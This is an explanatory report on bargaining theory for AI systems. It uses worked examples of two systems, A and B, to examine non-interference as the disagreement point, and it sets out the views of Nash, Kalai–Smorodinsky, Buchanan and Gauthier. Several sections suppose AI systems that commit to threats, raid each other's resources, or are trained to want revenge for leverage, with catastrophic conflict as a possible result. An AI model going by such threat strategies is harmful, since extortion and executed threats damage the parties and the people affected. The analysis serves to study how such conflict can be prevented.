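# Non-interference as the disagreement point in bargaining between AI systems

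## What the disagreement point is and why it matters for AI systems

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that two parties get if they fail to reach an agreement. A party has no reason to accept less than it would get without a deal, and the standard methods for dividing the gains from a deal measure those gains from this point. Changing the disagreement point therefore usually changes the agreement, even when the outcomes the parties could achieve together stay the same.

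One candidate for the disagreement point is the non-interference outcome, in which each party uses only what it holds and neither harms nor helps the other. This is appealing for AI systems that may one day negotiate over large stakes, whether for companies, for states or for themselves, because a system might then gain nothing by threatening the other side during negotiations. But it might also have new reasons to attack before negotiations begin, for instance to change what each side holds. Which of these happens depends a good deal on how non-interference comes to be the disagreement point.

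### The bargaining problem

The modern theory of bargaining starts with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash asked how much each of two people should expect to get when they can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, including outcomes that depend on chance.

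A bargaining problem then consists of a disagreement point and a feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs that the parties could reach by agreement, including an agreement to toss a coin. *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* (Chen and Maskin, 1999) points out that nothing else can affect the outcome in Nash's theory. Facts about who produced the goods, who deserves them or who could destroy whom matter only if they change the feasible set or the disagreement point.

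Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, worth 12 to him in total. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, worth 6 to him in total. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and receives everything except the hat, which leaves Bill with 24 and Jack with 11. If they fail to agree, each keeps his own things.

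That last step depends on an assumption in Nash's 1950 paper, which covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Jack cannot break Bill's bat, for example. Under that assumption, the absence of cooperation is non-interference, so nobody has to choose a disagreement point. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role, which opened the choice of disagreement point.

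### Two ways of dividing the gains

Write (a, b) for the disagreement point, with a for the first party and b for the second, and (x, y) for an agreement. The Nash solution is the feasible agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains:

(x − a) × (y − b), with x at least a and y at least b.

The product is large only when both gains are reasonably large, so the formula rules out agreements that give nearly everything to one side. Nash set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only this formula meets them. The solution should leave no way to make both parties better off, treat the parties alike when their situations are alike, and not depend on the units used to measure utility. The remaining condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the contentious one. It requires that removing agreements the parties would not have chosen leaves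 the result unchanged.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions also singles out exactly one solution. They gave up independence and required instead, roughly, that a party whose possibilities improve should not end up with less. Their solution depends on each party's ideal payoff, the most it could get while the other still gets its disagreement payoff. With X and Y for the two ideal payoffs, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which

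(x − a) / (y − b) = (X − a) / (Y − b).

In words, each party receives the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Suppose AI systems A and B can together produce 100 units of a resource and divide them in any way, except that A can use at most 65. Each system's payoff is the number of units it gets. Left alone, A gets 30 and B gets 20, so the non-interference outcome is (30, 20) and an agreement creates 50 additional units.

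With a disagreement point of (30, 20), the Nash solution maximises (x − 30)(y − 20) subject to x + y = 100, where x and y are A's and B's shares. The product is largest when both systems gain the same amount, 25 each, so A gets 55 and B gets 45. If their fallbacks were equal, they would split the 100 evenly, so the ten-unit difference in fallbacks shifts five units from B to A.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the surplus in proportion to each system's largest possible gain over its fallback. If B kept only its 20, there would be 80 left, but A can use no more than 65, so A's ideal payoff is 65, a gain of 35. If A kept only its 30, B could get 70, a gain of 50. Dividing the 50 units of surplus in the ratio 35 to 50 adds about 20.6 to A's fallback and 29.4 to B's, for totals of about 50.6 and 49.4. The cap of 65 lowers A's share because it reduces A's largest possible gain. It doesn't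 affect the Nash solution, which gives A 55, already below the cap. Without the cap, both solutions would give A 55 and B 45.

Definitions of the ideal payoff vary. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies bargaining among agents who cannot communicate, defines it as the best payoff a party could get anywhere in the feasible set, even if the other party would then fall below its fallback. On that definition, B's ideal payoff is 100, and A gets about 45.2 and B about 54.8 in the example. This report uses the narrower definition, which excludes outcomes that leave the other party below its fallback.

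Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because more models of offers and counter-offers lead to it. In the best-known kind, the parties take turns proposing a division, and each refusal carries a small risk that talks end permanently. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that as this risk approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, with the disagreement point set at what the parties get if talks end this way. The argument for Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule relies more on the idea that fairness requires a party with better possibilities to do better. Treutlein does not find that notion of fairness convincing, but no proof settles which rule is right.

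### Four candidates for the disagreement point

Both solutions take the disagreement point as given. Utility theory does not supply one, since a utility scale has no natural zero. There are at least four candidates, and they can differ widely.

Treutlein gives a game in which three of them differ. Two players, here called Row and Column, each choose an action. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

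| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The first two columns form a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would do well at (4, 4), but each has an incentive to deviate. Column can also play Right, which is bad for Column and terrible for Row.

In *uncooperative play*, the players make no agreement and each does what is best for itself. Row does better with Bottom whatever Column does, and Column does better with Middle whatever Row does, so they end at (3, 3). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its action alone.

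The disagreement point can instead be a *threat point*. Each player first commits to an action it will take if talks fail, and the Nash solution then divides the gains from there. Binmore and colleagues stress that the theory is meaningful only if these threats are real commitments. Column now commits to Right. Carrying out this threat would lower Column's payoff by 1 and Row's by 6 compared with uncooperative play, so the threat point is (−3, 2). The Nash solution measured from it gives Row 2.5 and Column 4.75, which leaves Row with less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* describes how other solutions can replace Nash's in the second step.

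A party's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Row can guarantee only −3, by playing Bottom, while Column can guarantee 3, by playing Middle. The pair (−3, 3) is an odd disagreement point because each level is worked out separately, assuming the other party does its worst, and no course of play produces both. Row gets −3 only if Column plays Right, and Column then gets 2.

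The table does not contain enough information to identify the *non-interference* outcome. Column's action Right might be an attack on Row, or the withdrawal of a service that Row had come to depend on. The payoffs would be the same in both cases, but only the withdrawal could count as leaving Row alone. Identifying the outcome therefore requires knowing what the actions are and what belongs to whom. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, proposes to settle this using the boundaries that separate each party from its surroundings.

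The candidates for the disagreement point sometimes coincide. In Treutlein's main model, each agent's actions contribute separately to everyone's payoffs, and without an agreement every agent pursues its own values, which comes close to non-interference. In Nash's barter example, the candidates coincide completely because neither man can do anything to the other. They differ when one party can gain by harming the other, or can commit itself to harm that would not benefit it, and capable AI systems could well be in that position.

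Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways the parties can fail to agree: one party walks out, an outside event breaks off the talks, or the talks go on forever. Only the payoffs from the last two count toward the disagreement point. What a party could get by walking out matters only if it exceeds what the party would get from the bargain anyway.

Suppose A and B are equally patient. If both can keep using what they hold while they negotiate, they get 30 and 20 for as long as they disagree, and the Nash solution gives them 55 and 45. If their resources instead stand idle during the talks, and they can get 30 and 20 only by quitting for good, bargaining starts from (0, 0) and gives them 50 each. Both do better than they would by quitting, so A's larger holdings don't increase its share. If A could get 60 by quitting, the agreement would give it exactly 60 and B the remaining 40. Even perfectly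 secure non-interference is therefore the disagreement point only if the parties receive its payoffs while they negotiate, not just after one quits.

### Why the question comes up for AI systems

AI systems might fail to reach an agreement when failure would be disastrous. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, calls this catastrophic bargaining failure, in which each side ends up much worse off than it would have been under a negotiated agreement and, in the worst case, humans go extinct. Torges argues that aligning AI systems, in the sense of making them do what their developers want, would not remove this risk. Both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one.

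On this account, greater bargaining skill would not remove it either. Systems from different developers may have different rules for deciding which agreements are acceptable, and no rule is uniquely rational. They may also have different prior beliefs, so that one system takes the other's serious threat for a bluff. A system might refuse an offer knowing that war will follow, because it is committed to rejecting unfair offers. It could have acquired this commitment in training, or the commitment could have been built in to make the system harder to exploit.

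Suppose, in the example of A and B, that A's developer gave it the Nash solution and B's developer gave it Kalai and Smorodinsky's. A demands 55 units and B demands 49.4, which adds up to 104.4 out of 100. If both hold firm, they lose the entire surplus of 50 over a difference of 4.4. Agreeing in advance on one rule would solve this, but the choice of rule affects how much each side gets. Torges describes the result as incompatibility problems all the way down. The disagreement point raises the same difficulty, because A will like a baseline that reflects its larger holdings and B will not.

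Torges's argument is conceptual, and its evidence is mostly by analogy. Some of it comes from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent of the sum across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with 42 to 48 per cent among Western students. These results give reason to expect that bargainers with different upbringings will have different ideas of a fair offer, but they are weak evidence of how often AI systems would let a deal collapse over such a difference.

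Threats can do damage even where deals succeed. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people with different values could reach a very good future by trading with one another. They are fairly hopeful about trade, since advanced AI might make contracts that nobody can break, but they think threats could spoil it. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If Bob gives in, he loses resources to uses he considers worthless. If he refuses and Alice follows through, he considers the result even worse.

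How much this matters depends on one's moral view. If bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, or take far fewer resources to bring about, executed threats could wipe out most of the future's value while using only a small share of its resources. On views that do not give bad outcomes such weight, a small share of executed threats does less harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they have to extortion even if no threat is carried out. They doubt that all parties would accept the obvious remedy, a legal order that forbids threats, or that it would last. They say they have not looked into the subject in depth.

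Non-interference seems to address both worries. If everyone measured gains from (30, 20), a threat to push the other side below its fallback would not change the split. If failed talks really ended at (30, 20), a clash of rules could lose A and B at most the 50 units of surplus and would not lead to war.

Whether non-interference is a good baseline for dividing gains is a separate question from whether it would really happen if talks failed. Two systems could adopt a rule that divides gains from a non-interference baseline of (30, 20) even though a breakdown would lead to fighting. If A expected to come out of the fight with 60, it would soon abandon a rule that awarded it 55. Secure defences, on the other hand, might guarantee that a breakdown leaves each system with what it has, while the two still argue about whether unequal holdings are a fair starting point.

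## Calculation: how threats change the split

When two parties can hurt each other, the disagreement point depends on what each threatens to do. Nash's 1953 model covers this situation for people whose interests partly conflict and who can make enforceable agreements.

### Nash's model of threats

*Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026), a paper on solution concepts for games, briefly restates the model. Each party first chooses a threat. Once both threats are known, each party demands a payoff. The parties carry out a joint plan that meets both demands if one exists, and otherwise they carry out their threats.

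The demands alone do little to determine the split. With 100 units to share, demands of 90 and 10 are as compatible as demands of 50 and 50. In either case, a party that asked for more would trigger the threats, and a party that asked for less would get less. Nash reached a single answer by making the limit on feasible demands slightly uncertain, so that a slightly larger demand carries a slightly higher risk of failure. Abreu and Pearce (2007) explain in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* that only the Nash solution survives as this uncertainty shrinks to zero. One can therefore skip the demands and apply the Nash solution directly to the disagreement point that the threats produce.

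The final agreement leaves no way to make one party better off without making the other worse off, so a threat that raises one party's payoff lowers the other's. The parties therefore have directly opposed interests when they choose their threats. Nash showed that this game has only one pair of equilibrium payoffs, even when several pairs of threats produce those payoffs.

All of this assumes that threats are binding. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, point out that Nash's theory needs an "umpire" to make the parties carry out their threats, because a party can improve its share with a threat that it would prefer not to execute. Without an umpire, a party would usually not attack after talks failed, because attacking would leave it worse off. The calculations below assume an umpire or a substitute, unless otherwise stated.

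### When a threat pays

Suppose that two systems can divide 100 units in any way, so that each unit A gives up is a unit B receives. Write dA and dB for what they get if talks fail. If A's share is x, the two gains are x − dA and 100 − x − dB. These add up to the same total whatever x is, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Setting the gains equal gives

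x = (100 + dA − dB) / 2.

A's share depends on the difference between the two fallbacks, not their levels. If failed talks became 50 units worse for both sides, the split would stay the same. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* reaches the same result in a different way. Each party gets half of the most they can make together, adjusted for the advantage it could win in a contest where each tries only to come out ahead of the other.

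If A threatens an attack that would harm A by c units and B by h units, dA falls by c and dB falls by h, so A's share rises by (h − c)/2. A threat therefore benefits the party making it when the attack would harm the other party more.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out that if you become able to take an action that you don't care about, but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, this rule entitles you to $500. This gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt other people, purely to gain leverage in negotiations.

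The rule at least excludes threats that would hurt the player making them more than they would hurt the target. Kalai and Kalai compare two games in which one player can either leave both players with 2 units or reduce the other's payoff to 0. If the punisher loses nothing by punishing, the punisher gets 3 of the 4 units available. If the punisher would lose more than the 2 units the other player loses, each gets 2. A solution that starts from security levels gives the punisher 3 in both games because it ignores the punisher's own loss.

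### Threats between A and B

In the example of A and B, A can use at most 65 of the 100 units, and the non-interference outcome is (30, 20). Suppose A can give up 5 of its own payoff to destroy 20 of B's, and B can give up 5 of its own to destroy 10 of A's. The table shows the result of each combination of threats, with A's figure first.

| Who threatens | Payoffs if talks fail | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
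|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30, 20 | 55, 45 | 50.6, 49.4 |
| Only A | 25, 0 | 62.5, 37.5 | 51.1, 48.9 |
| Only B | 20, 15 | 52.5, 47.5 | 46.6, 53.4 |
| Both | 15, −5 | 60, 40 | 47.1, 52.9 |

Under the Nash solution, threatening gains A 7.5 and B 2.5, whatever the other does. Both therefore threaten, which makes the threat point (15, −5) and moves the split from 55/45 to 60/40. B loses 5 units, but it would lose another 2.5 if it alone withdrew its threat. As long as the talks succeed, neither side destroys anything and the total is still 100.

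With Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, threatening is again each side's best choice, but A's threat is now worth only about half a unit to A, while B's is worth about 4 to B. The split moves from 50.6/49.4 to 47.1/52.9, so A loses from the exchange of threats even though it has the more destructive weapon.

This happens because the rule divides the surplus in proportion to each system's largest possible gain, and A can't use more than 65. If only A threatens, B's largest possible gain rises from 50 to 75, because B would start from a much worse position, while A's rises only from 35 to 40 because of the cap. A's fraction of the surplus therefore falls from 41 to 35 per cent, which almost cancels the benefit of worsening B's fallback. B has no such cap, and its threat leaves A's fraction at 41 per cent of a surplus that has grown by 15, so A recovers about 6 of the 10 units it loses from its fallback.

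Without the cap, both rules would give 60/40. This follows from a more general result in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), that all the major solutions agree when the parties can pay each other freely. In the paper's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One makes $3 per customer and the other $1, and if both go to the beach they split the customers and earn $300 and $100. Suppose that this is the threat point and that they can't pay each other. The Nash solution has them toss a coin for the beach, for average earnings of $420 and $140, while a rule that equalises their gains gives $360 and $160. If they can pay each other, both rules give $440 and $240. The first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to the second, who earns $80 at the airport.

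So who profits from threats depends on the choice of bargaining solution only when something limits what the parties can transfer. That could easily happen between AI systems, for example if one of them has little use for more than a certain amount of a resource and there is nothing else it could accept in exchange.

### What a fixed baseline removes and what it leaves

If A and B measure gains from (30, 20) whatever weapons they hold, only the top row of the table applies, and the negotiation no longer creates the incentive Diffractor describes to invent harms.

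Each system can still refuse to cooperate, which gives it substantial leverage. Of B's 45 units, 25 depend on A's consent. Kalai and Kalai's "sacrifice game" isolates this leverage. One player can either give up $1 so that the other gets $3, or decline, leaving both with nothing. In the solution, the first player makes the sacrifice and receives $2 in return, so each gains $1. Neither player threatens harm, and the first profits only because it was free to decline.

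Refusing can also look much like a threat. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one neighbour can water a lawn, which is worth 1 to her and 5 to the man next door. Carrying out a threat not to water would leave her 1 worse off and him 5 worse off, so by the rule above the threat shifts 2 units to her, and they end up with 3 each. This seems reasonable if they share the lawn. If she owns it, Kalai and Kalai think it may be unfair for her to charge him for watering her own grass. Anyone who uses non-interference as the disagreement point has to decide whether leaving the lawn dry counts as non-interference.

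What each side holds also still affects the split. Kalai and Kalai describe a joint venture between a manufacturer and a distributor in which the manufacturer can sell to an outside buyer instead. Once the outside price exceeds the production cost, each extra dollar in that price moves 50 cents from the distributor to the manufacturer, until the distributor adds no value. By the same arithmetic, A would gain half a unit for every unit it added to its own 30 or took from B's 20 before the baseline took effect. A fixed baseline therefore still leaves reasons to spend on weapons before talks.

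Using non-interference as the disagreement point also does not stop A from demanding 65 and refusing anything less. But a party that expects a large share has more to lose if talks collapse, which gives it some reason to limit its demands. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) models players who each choose how tough to be, where greater toughness always adds to the risk of breakdown. With identical players, the only equilibrium is an equal split.

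Diffractor suggests a different way to make threats unprofitable. The disagreement point would be an equilibrium in which, after talks fail, each party does what is best for itself given what the other does. Neither A nor B would then attack, since the attacker would lose 5 and gain nothing, so the fallback would again be (30, 20). The two approaches give different fallbacks when attacking is profitable in itself, for instance because the attacker can keep what it takes.

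There may also be many such equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. Diffractor's later ROSE value is a more developed attempt at the same problem. A commenter on the post objected that agents would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, to move the equilibrium in their favour. For an AI system, this might mean training it to want revenge, so that it would really carry out an attack that would otherwise not be worth making. The commenter did not consider the objection very strong, because bargaining schemes of this kind may not reward honesty about preferences anyway.

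### If the baseline exists only on paper

Critch observes that what people get outside a negotiation often depends on what happens during it. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, you might have them arrested instead of just going home. A fixed fallback makes sense only if the parties can walk away safely.

The 2007 model by Abreu and Pearce can be used to calculate how much threats change the split. Two parties bargain over time, collect payoffs while they wait, and can sign a binding contract at any moment. Each has a small chance of being a stubborn type, which sticks to a fixed plan of demands and actions. Rational parties imitate stubborn ones, and each waits for the other to give in.

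As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, each party can secure almost exactly its payoff from Nash's threat model by demanding that payoff, accepting nothing less, and taking Nash's threatened action while it waits. The harm happens during the wait, so no umpire has to enforce it afterwards. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), Abreu and Pearce likewise find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated interaction than in Nash's one-off setting. Both results still assume that the parties can sign binding contracts.

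Suppose A holds out for 60, which offers B 40, and B holds out for 45, which offers A 55. All payoffs are per month. If both attack while they wait, A gets 15 and B gets −5. Each is waiting for the chance of 5 more than it has been offered. For each month it waits, B loses 45, the difference between the offer of 40 and the −5 it gets, while A loses only 40. B loses more by waiting, so in the model it gives in almost immediately, and the split is 60/40.

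Suppose that secure defences rule out attacks, so that A gets 30 a month and B gets 20 while they wait. B then loses 20 for each month of waiting and A loses 25, again for the chance of 5 more. This time A gives in, and the split is 55/45. Secure defences therefore lead to the same split as the non-interference baseline, even if neither system has agreed to that baseline.

### When talks can break down

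Threats have cost nothing so far because every negotiation has ended in a deal. Diffractor notes that if talks sometimes fail, parties start to wish they had committed to something else. Let q be the chance that talks break down for reasons neither system controls, such as a misread message, and suppose that both then carry out their threats. A expects

60(1 − q) + 15q = 60 − 45q.

If non-interference is both the baseline and what really happens after a breakdown, A expects

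55(1 − q) + 30q = 55 − 25q.

A expects more without threats than with them only when q, the chance of breakdown, exceeds 25 per cent. B expects 40 − 45q with threats and 45 − 25q without them, so it prefers non-interference whatever q is. When q is 10 per cent, A expects 55.5 with threats and 52.5 without, while B expects 35.5 with threats and 42.5 without. Accepting non-interference then lowers A's expected payoff by 3 units and raises B's by 7.

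A failure rate of one negotiation in four is very high, and even above it A might not accept non-interference, because the comparison assumes that both systems keep their threats. B's threat gains it 2.5 if talks succeed and loses it 5 if they fail, so B would do better to drop the threat once the failure rate, q, exceeds about 33 per cent. A would keep its own threat up to 60 per cent. When q is between 25 and 33 per cent, both systems keep threatening although both would be better off under non-interference. Between 33 and 60 per cent, only A threatens, and it again does better than under non-interference.

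These thresholds assume that a breakdown really leads to non-interference. If A accepted non-interference as the baseline for dividing gains but a breakdown still led to (15, −5), A's expected payoff would be 55 − 40q. That is less than 60 − 45q for every q below 100 per cent, so A would have no reason to accept the baseline.

The roles reverse under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, where A prefers non-interference at any q and B objects to it until q reaches about 12 per cent. The thresholds may also change with the model of negotiation. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) rebuilt Nash's model with alternating offers and an outside risk of breakdown, and also studied a version without commitment. Its results matched the standard ones only with added assumptions.

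### Why the stronger party may refuse

Under the Nash solution, A is the stronger party because its threat harms B by 15 units more than it harms A, while B's threat harms A by only 5 units more than it harms B. A gains half the difference, 5 units, from the exchange of threats. This kind of strength is separate from wealth. If each system could wipe out the other's fallback without harming itself, the threat point would be (0, 0) and the split 50/50. A, as the richer system, would then favour the non-interference baseline, and B would resist it. Esteban and Sákovics consider it a defect of the Nash solution that more destructive conflict brings the division closer to equal, regardless of the parties' relative power.

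B might compensate A for agreeing to non-interference. If q is the probability of breakdown, the risk of breakdown reduces the two systems' combined expected payoff by 90q when they would carry out their threats and by 50q when they would leave each other alone. Non-interference therefore gains them 40q. If they bargain over this gain with their threats still in place, the Nash solution gives each of them half, so A expects 60 − 25q and B expects 40 − 25q. Compared with the non-interference baseline, this transfers 5 units from B to A, however small the risk of breakdown. B is safe from attack, but if the talks succeed the split is still 60/40, as it was under threats.

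The result is different if the parties choose between threats and non-interference before they know which of them will be stronger. With an even chance of being in either position, each expects 50 − 45q with threats and 50 − 25q with non-interference. Both would then choose non-interference if there were any risk of breakdown.

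## Philosophical argument: should bargaining start from non-interference?

Calculation can show who would lose under a non-interference baseline, but not whether the loser has any reason to accept it. Philosophers and economists have argued about this within social contract theory, which explains moral rules or political authority by what people would agree to. In one branch, contractarianism, theorists assume that these people are mainly self-interested and try to derive all moral norms from their agreement.

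The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes a difficulty in choosing the disagreement point. If a contractarian theory puts moral limits on that point from the start, it isn't clear what the agreement adds. If there are no limits, the outcome may be what the philosopher John Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage".

### Three starting points

In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan imagines two people on an island without law. If they left each other alone, one would put in six units of effort and get ten units of bananas, and the other would put in five and get twelve. Buchanan calls this an arbitrary starting point, because neither would stay there. Each can gain by taking some of the other's stock, so both divert effort from growing food to stealing and guarding it, until neither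 can gain by changing only their own behavior.

The result is the "natural distribution", which corresponds to uncooperative play. Buchanan thinks that people can negotiate only from this distribution, and that their first contract will be an agreement to disarm. If one person is much stronger, this contract may amount to slavery, with the weaker person working for the stronger and keeping slightly more than bare subsistence.

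John Harsanyi, another economist, started from the threat point instead. Buchanan's natural distribution differs in that it includes only harm that benefits whoever does it. In the earlier example, A could destroy 20 of B's units but would lose 5 of its own. That attack affects Harsanyi's baseline but not Buchanan's, because A would gain nothing by carrying it out after talks had failed.

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected both. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he argued that the starting point must exclude all taking of advantage, by which he meant making oneself better off by making others worse off.

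Comparing Buchanan's baseline with Gauthier's requires an example in which an attacker gains more than it spends. Suppose A and B still hold 30 and 20 and can produce 100 together, but A can now use any amount, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same split. All payoffs are per month. In one version, only A raids, spending 4 units to take 10 from B, while B spends 2 guarding the rest. This leaves them with 36 and 8. In the other version, both raid, leaving them with 27 and 11.

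| Starting point | Payoffs without agreement | Split if they only make peace | Split if they also produce together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | 30, 20 | 30, 20 | 55, 45 |
| Only A raids | 36, 8 | 39, 11 | 64, 36 |
| Both raid | 27, 11 | 33, 17 | 58, 42 |

A therefore still gains 9 units a month from its raids after it stops raiding. In the peace deal, B gives up 9 of its 20 units to be left alone, and in the larger deal, B's share falls from 45 to 36.

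### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier took his condition from John Locke, who allowed people to claim things from the common stock provided they left "enough, and as good" for others. In Gauthier's version, nobody may worsen someone else's situation unless they must to avoid worsening their own. *Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) also quotes a shorter version, which "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another".

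I worsen your situation if I leave you worse off than you could have expected to be in my absence, so failing to help you does not count. B has no complaint under the proviso if A declines to work with it, so refusing to cooperate remains a legitimate source of leverage.

The proviso also permits some harm. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek 1994) repeats Gauthier's example of someone who dumps waste in a river upstream of another person. If the two have no other contact, the polluter may be doing nothing wrong, because he would be no better off if nobody lived downstream. The proviso rules out A's raids, however, because without B there would be nothing to raid. Gauthier's baseline for bargaining between A and B is therefore the non-interference outcome of (30, 20).

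Gauthier measures each party's concession as a fraction of the most it could have gained. His rule divides the gains so that the largest of these fractions is as small as possible. With two parties, this rule gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

### Would coerced terms last?

Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to accept the proviso even if they don't care about fairness. His argument against Buchanan is about what happens after the fighting stops.

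Suppose that both systems were raiding, and that they make peace on the terms in the last row of the table, so B now pays A 3 units a month. If B stopped paying, A could punish it only by returning to the fighting, which would leave A with 27. If A accepted the loss of the payments, it would have 30. As Torek reconstructs the argument, A's threat to resume fighting is unreal because doing so would benefit no one, so it would be irrational for B to keep paying. Gauthier adds that paying rewards predators after they have given up predation, and invites others to use force before they negotiate. He concludes that the rational agreement lets each party keep what it has.

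This is a good argument for the case where both systems raid, but it fails when only A does. B then pays 9 units a month. If B stops, A has 30 and can get 36 by raiding again, so A will raid. B would fall to 8, less than the 11 it has left after paying. B's best choice is to keep paying, so the arrangement is stable. Gauthier's argument works only if the stronger party would also be worse off fighting than under non-interference.

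Buchanan had already made the same distinction. If both people prefer keeping their own produce to the natural distribution, he expects "a strong attraction" towards that arrangement, because it is simple and both can recognise it. If one of them does better by preying on the other, that person will not agree to non-interference until the other hands over enough goods or resources to make peace the better option. Each can then agree to respect what the other has.

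Gauthier's objection may still apply to the transfer. B has no regular payment to stop once it has handed over the resources, but the predator might prefer a new round of raids, starting from its improved position, to both the new arrangement and the old conflict. Buchanan checks only that the predator prefers the new arrangement to the old conflict. He treats the temptation to raid again as a problem of enforcement. He thinks the prospect of falling back into conflict may be enough to deter cheating between two people, but larger groups need an outside enforcer.

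Gauthier's argument looks more effective against Harsanyi's baseline, since the threats behind it would usually not be worth carrying out once talks had failed. But as Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, Gauthier's theory assumes that people can change how they make decisions, for instance by becoming people who keep agreements even when they would gain by breaking them. Someone who can do that could presumably also become a person who carries out threats, so Gauthier would have to explain why only one of these changes is rational.

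In his next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan gives a rival account of what makes agreements last. People are more likely to respect an existing division when they cannot expect to gain much by renegotiating it. He imagines two people who would get 10 and 2 in the natural distribution and who agree on 15 and 7. Later, the first person believes that a fight would leave them with 6 each. To avoid that outcome, he may accept a new division of, say, 13 and 9. On this account, agreements have to follow the balance of power, so a non-interference baseline would not last if that balance shifted far enough and the baseline stayed the same.

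Gauthier claims only that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, not that coercive arrangements always collapse. Where such cooperation persists, he says, it depends on ideology, entrenched history or differences in technology. These undermine the equal rationality of persons that his theory presupposes. Allowing for these exceptions is a large concession if the question is how two unequal parties would actually behave, because a difference in technology may be what makes one of them stronger.

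### Refusing unfair terms

A weaker party might instead refuse any deal that gives it less than a fair share, a disposition Gauthier calls narrow compliance. Someone who is broadly compliant accepts any deal that is better for them than no deal, and Gauthier thinks such people invite others to demand most of the gains. If everyone refused unfair deals, nobody would gain by demanding them.

If A and B can produce 100 units together, B can insist on the 45 it would get from a non-interference baseline. A would do better to accept and get 55 than to raid and get 36. But A can likewise insist on 64, and B would then have to choose between accepting 36 and getting 8 while A raids.

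If neither gives in, A loses 19 units for each month of delay (the 55 it could have had, minus 36) and B loses 28. Each is holding out for 9 more. In Abreu and Pearce's model, the party that loses more from waiting gives in, so here B would. If secure defences prevented raids, A would give in instead, as in the earlier example. Narrow compliance is therefore a good strategy for the weaker party only when the stronger one cannot interfere.

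The argument might work better in a larger population, where A needs many partners and all of them refuse unfair terms. But Koons describes a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found with it. People who accept unfair deals benefit when others refuse them, because refusals discourage unfair demands, and they can also trade with those who make such demands. In one of Koons's examples, two people get 2 each if both refuse unfair deals and 1 each if both accept them. If only one accepts, that person gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each does better by accepting, so both end up with 1.

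Koons's remedy is to refuse to deal with anyone who makes unfair demands, anyone who accepts them, anyone who deals with people who accept them, and so on. Once enough people follow this rule, nobody gains by abandoning it alone. The rule works only if people can recognise one another's dispositions fairly well, which Gauthier's theory also assumes throughout.

It also works for any idea of fairness. A population that would deal only on Buchanan's terms would be as stable as one that insisted on Gauthier's. Koons therefore treats the choice of a standard as a coordination problem. If two people adopt the same standard, the one it favours gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they adopt different standards, both get nothing, so each would rather accept the less favourable standard than fail to agree. Koons thinks people usually settle such problems by choosing whatever stands out, and often by following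 precedent. A group may keep the standard it already has, even if that standard is arbitrary.

Non-interference could stand out in this way because it is easy to describe. That gives self-interested parties a reason to adopt it if they have no strong preference between standards. The reason is weaker for A, which gets 55 under one standard and 64 under the other.

### A fight that nobody has to prepare for

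An alternative to Gauthier's baseline is what would actually happen without an agreement, including the harm each party can do to the other. Koons initially finds this more natural, because it is the situation a person would face after leaving the agreement. He calls it a Hobbesian baseline, after Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government, and calls Gauthier's Lockean.

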